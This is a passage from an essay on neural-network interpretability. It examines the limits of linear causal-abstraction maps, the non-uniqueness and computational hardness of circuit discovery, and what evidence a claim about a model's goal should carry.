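But a linear map can find only variables that the network stores along straight directions or in flat subspaces. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require networks to store variables this way, and networks calculate with nonlinear functions. Sutter and colleagues cite studies in which language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. A linear map can still isolate the plane that contains the circle if the researcher gives the variable two coordinates. Other encodings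 may have no such plane. When the linear score fell in the third layer of the small network, a researcher couldn't tell from the score alone whether the network had stopped using the variable or had started storing it differently.

Linear maps can also succeed too easily. Suppose another adding network has three units in one layer:

h₁ = x + y + z

h₂ = x + y − z

h₃ = x − y + z

Its output is h₁. We can get x + y as (h₁ + h₂)/2 and z as (h₁ − h₂)/2. We can also get x + z as (h₁ + h₃)/2 and y as (h₁ − h₃)/2. We can test both orders of addition using the same base and source inputs as before.

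| Algorithm | Value from the source | Value kept from the base | Prediction | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| add x and y first | x + y = 9 | z = 3 | 12 | 12 |
| add x and z first | x + z = 13 | y = 2 | 15 | 15 |

Both algorithms pass for every pair of inputs, although they add in different orders. This layer already contains the finished sum. If we set h₂ and h₃ to zero, the output is still right for every ordinary input, so the network doesn't use them. They affect the result of a swap only because the map uses them to compute what to write into h₁.

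Sutter and colleagues mention related cases that other researchers call interpretability illusions, where an intervention works through a different pathway from the one it is supposed to test. Defenders of the method reply that whether these are illusions depends on the definition of causation. By the definition based on swaps, both orders of addition are correct abstractions of the three-unit network. Finding out which calculation normally produces the answer requires a further test, removing h₂ and h₃.

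### Several circuits for one behaviour

Another strategy is to look for a circuit, a small part of the network that produces the behaviour by itself, and then interpret that part. Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) tested both strategies on networks that compute simple logical functions and are small enough for a program to list every candidate explanation. They found several circuits for the same behaviour and several interpretations of the same circuit. They also found that several algorithms fitted the same network, and that one algorithm could be matched to different parts of it.

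A network with four hidden units shows how this can happen. Its task is to output 1 when exactly one of two switches is on. It outputs 1 when its units' contributions add up to more than zero.

| Unit | Active when | Contribution when active |
|---|---|---|
| p | at least one switch is on | +1 |
| q | both switches are on | −1 |
| r | only the first switch is on | +1 |
| s | only the second switch is on | +1 |

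Six of the 16 possible sets of units give the right answer for every input. Two of these are minimal, meaning that removing any unit would make some answers wrong. One contains p and q, and its algorithm is "at least one, but not both". The other contains r and s, and its algorithm is "only the first, or only the second". A program that removes units one at a time, whenever the answers stay correct, will end with r and s if it tries removing p and q first, and with p and q if it tries removing r and s first. The algorithm it reports therefore depends on the order in which it tries the units, although all four contribute to the output of the intact network.

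Checking every set soon becomes impossible, since a network with 100 units has about 10³⁰ sets. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked whether cleverer methods could avoid checking every set in multi-layer perceptrons, simple networks that also form part of transformers. Deciding whether some circuit of at most a given size reproduces the network's answer to a single input is NP-complete, like the approximate grouping problem that Kiefer and Tang studied. Requiring the circuit to work for all inputs puts the problem in a class that computer scientists believe is harder still. Keeping the network shallow doesn't remove the difficulty. They also rule out five standard kinds of approximation, assuming, as most computer scientists do, that these complexity classes differ.

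Matching a network on every input is much harder than matching it on one input, or on a finite list that a program can check. This may explain why some circuits look faithful on a test set but fail on other inputs.

Adolfi and colleagues also identify an easier goal, a quasi-minimal circuit, which gives the right answer and contains at least one known unit whose removal would change that answer. It may contain any number of useless units. We can find one by removing units in any order until the answer changes, then putting the last one back. An automated method by Arthur Conmy and colleagues does something close to this when it removes components that have little effect. Adolfi and colleagues think this similarity explains why such methods give interesting results without reliably finding minimal circuits.

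A program that removes one unit at a time can also stop before it reaches a minimal circuit. For example, two units might always cancel each other out. Removing either one alone makes the answer wrong, so the program keeps both, even though removing them together would be safe.

These hardness results describe the worst case. Trained networks might have a structure that makes good circuits easier to find, although Adolfi and colleagues say the evidence so far is against this.

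### What the remedies cost

The most common remedy is to restrict the maps. This makes it possible to fail the test, but the result then depends on an assumption about how the network stores information. A linear search can miss an algorithm that the network stores in another form, and it can also find a calculation that the network never performs, as the three-unit network shows.

Another remedy is to test the map on new kinds of input. In the experiment with names, a map that had scored perfectly on familiar names failed this test. However, someone has to decide which inputs count as new, and a map trained on too few names might fail on others even if the network uses the proposed variable. The test also doesn't help with the three-unit network, since both orders of addition pass for all numbers.

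We could also prefer the simplest explanation, measured by the combined length of the map and the algorithm. Millhouse's criterion for real patterns works in a similar way. The Pythia results offer some support, because simpler maps became sufficient during training. The largest model needed a map of several layers before training but eventually needed only one. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much extra complexity a given gain in accuracy justifies. Researchers debated the same question about probes without resolving it. A network may also have learned a messy algorithm, and a strong preference for simplicity would then lead us to report a tidier one that it doesn't follow.

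Researchers can partly avoid the problem by choosing the algorithm before training the network. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) uses interchange interventions during training to give a network the causal structure of a chosen algorithm. Such networks could also help test search methods, because we know what the search should find. But this doesn't tell us what is inside networks trained in the usual way.

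Finally, we can accept several descriptions. Rubenstein and colleagues say there is no such thing as a "correct" model, and they give no criterion for choosing among exact transformations. Often this does no harm, because one description is a coarser version of another or because either is good enough for the job. An engineer who only wants to predict the four-unit network's answers can use either algorithm. The choice matters when the descriptions imply different results for something we plan to do. For example, someone who plans to remove unit p needs to know that r and s will still produce the right answers without it.

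### Evidence for a claim about goals

The disagreement can matter a lot when researchers claim to have found a model's goal. Suppose a delivery robot has learned its job in a building where parcels always arrive beside a red door. Researchers find an internal variable that seems to hold the parcel's location. When they swap its value between two runs, the robot in each run goes to the location from the other run. The swaps support the hypothesis that the robot's goal is to reach the parcel, but they also support the hypothesis that its goal is to reach the red door, because the two are always in the same place.

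I think a claim of this kind should come with at least the following evidence:

- the types of map the researchers allowed, and the score of the same search on an untrained network and on one that can't do the task
- the score on kinds of input that were absent when the map was trained
- the scores of rival algorithms after an equally thorough search
- the effect of removing the variable on the model's ordinary behaviour
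- a successful prediction, made in advance, about a situation in which the rival descriptions disagree

For the robot, the last item means moving the parcel away from the red door. If the robot still goes to the parcel, the researchers can reject the simple hypothesis about the door, but others may remain. For instance, the robot might be looking for cardboard boxes, and would go to an empty one if it saw no parcel. Each new test can rule out only the rival hypotheses that somebody has thought of or that a program has included among its candidates.
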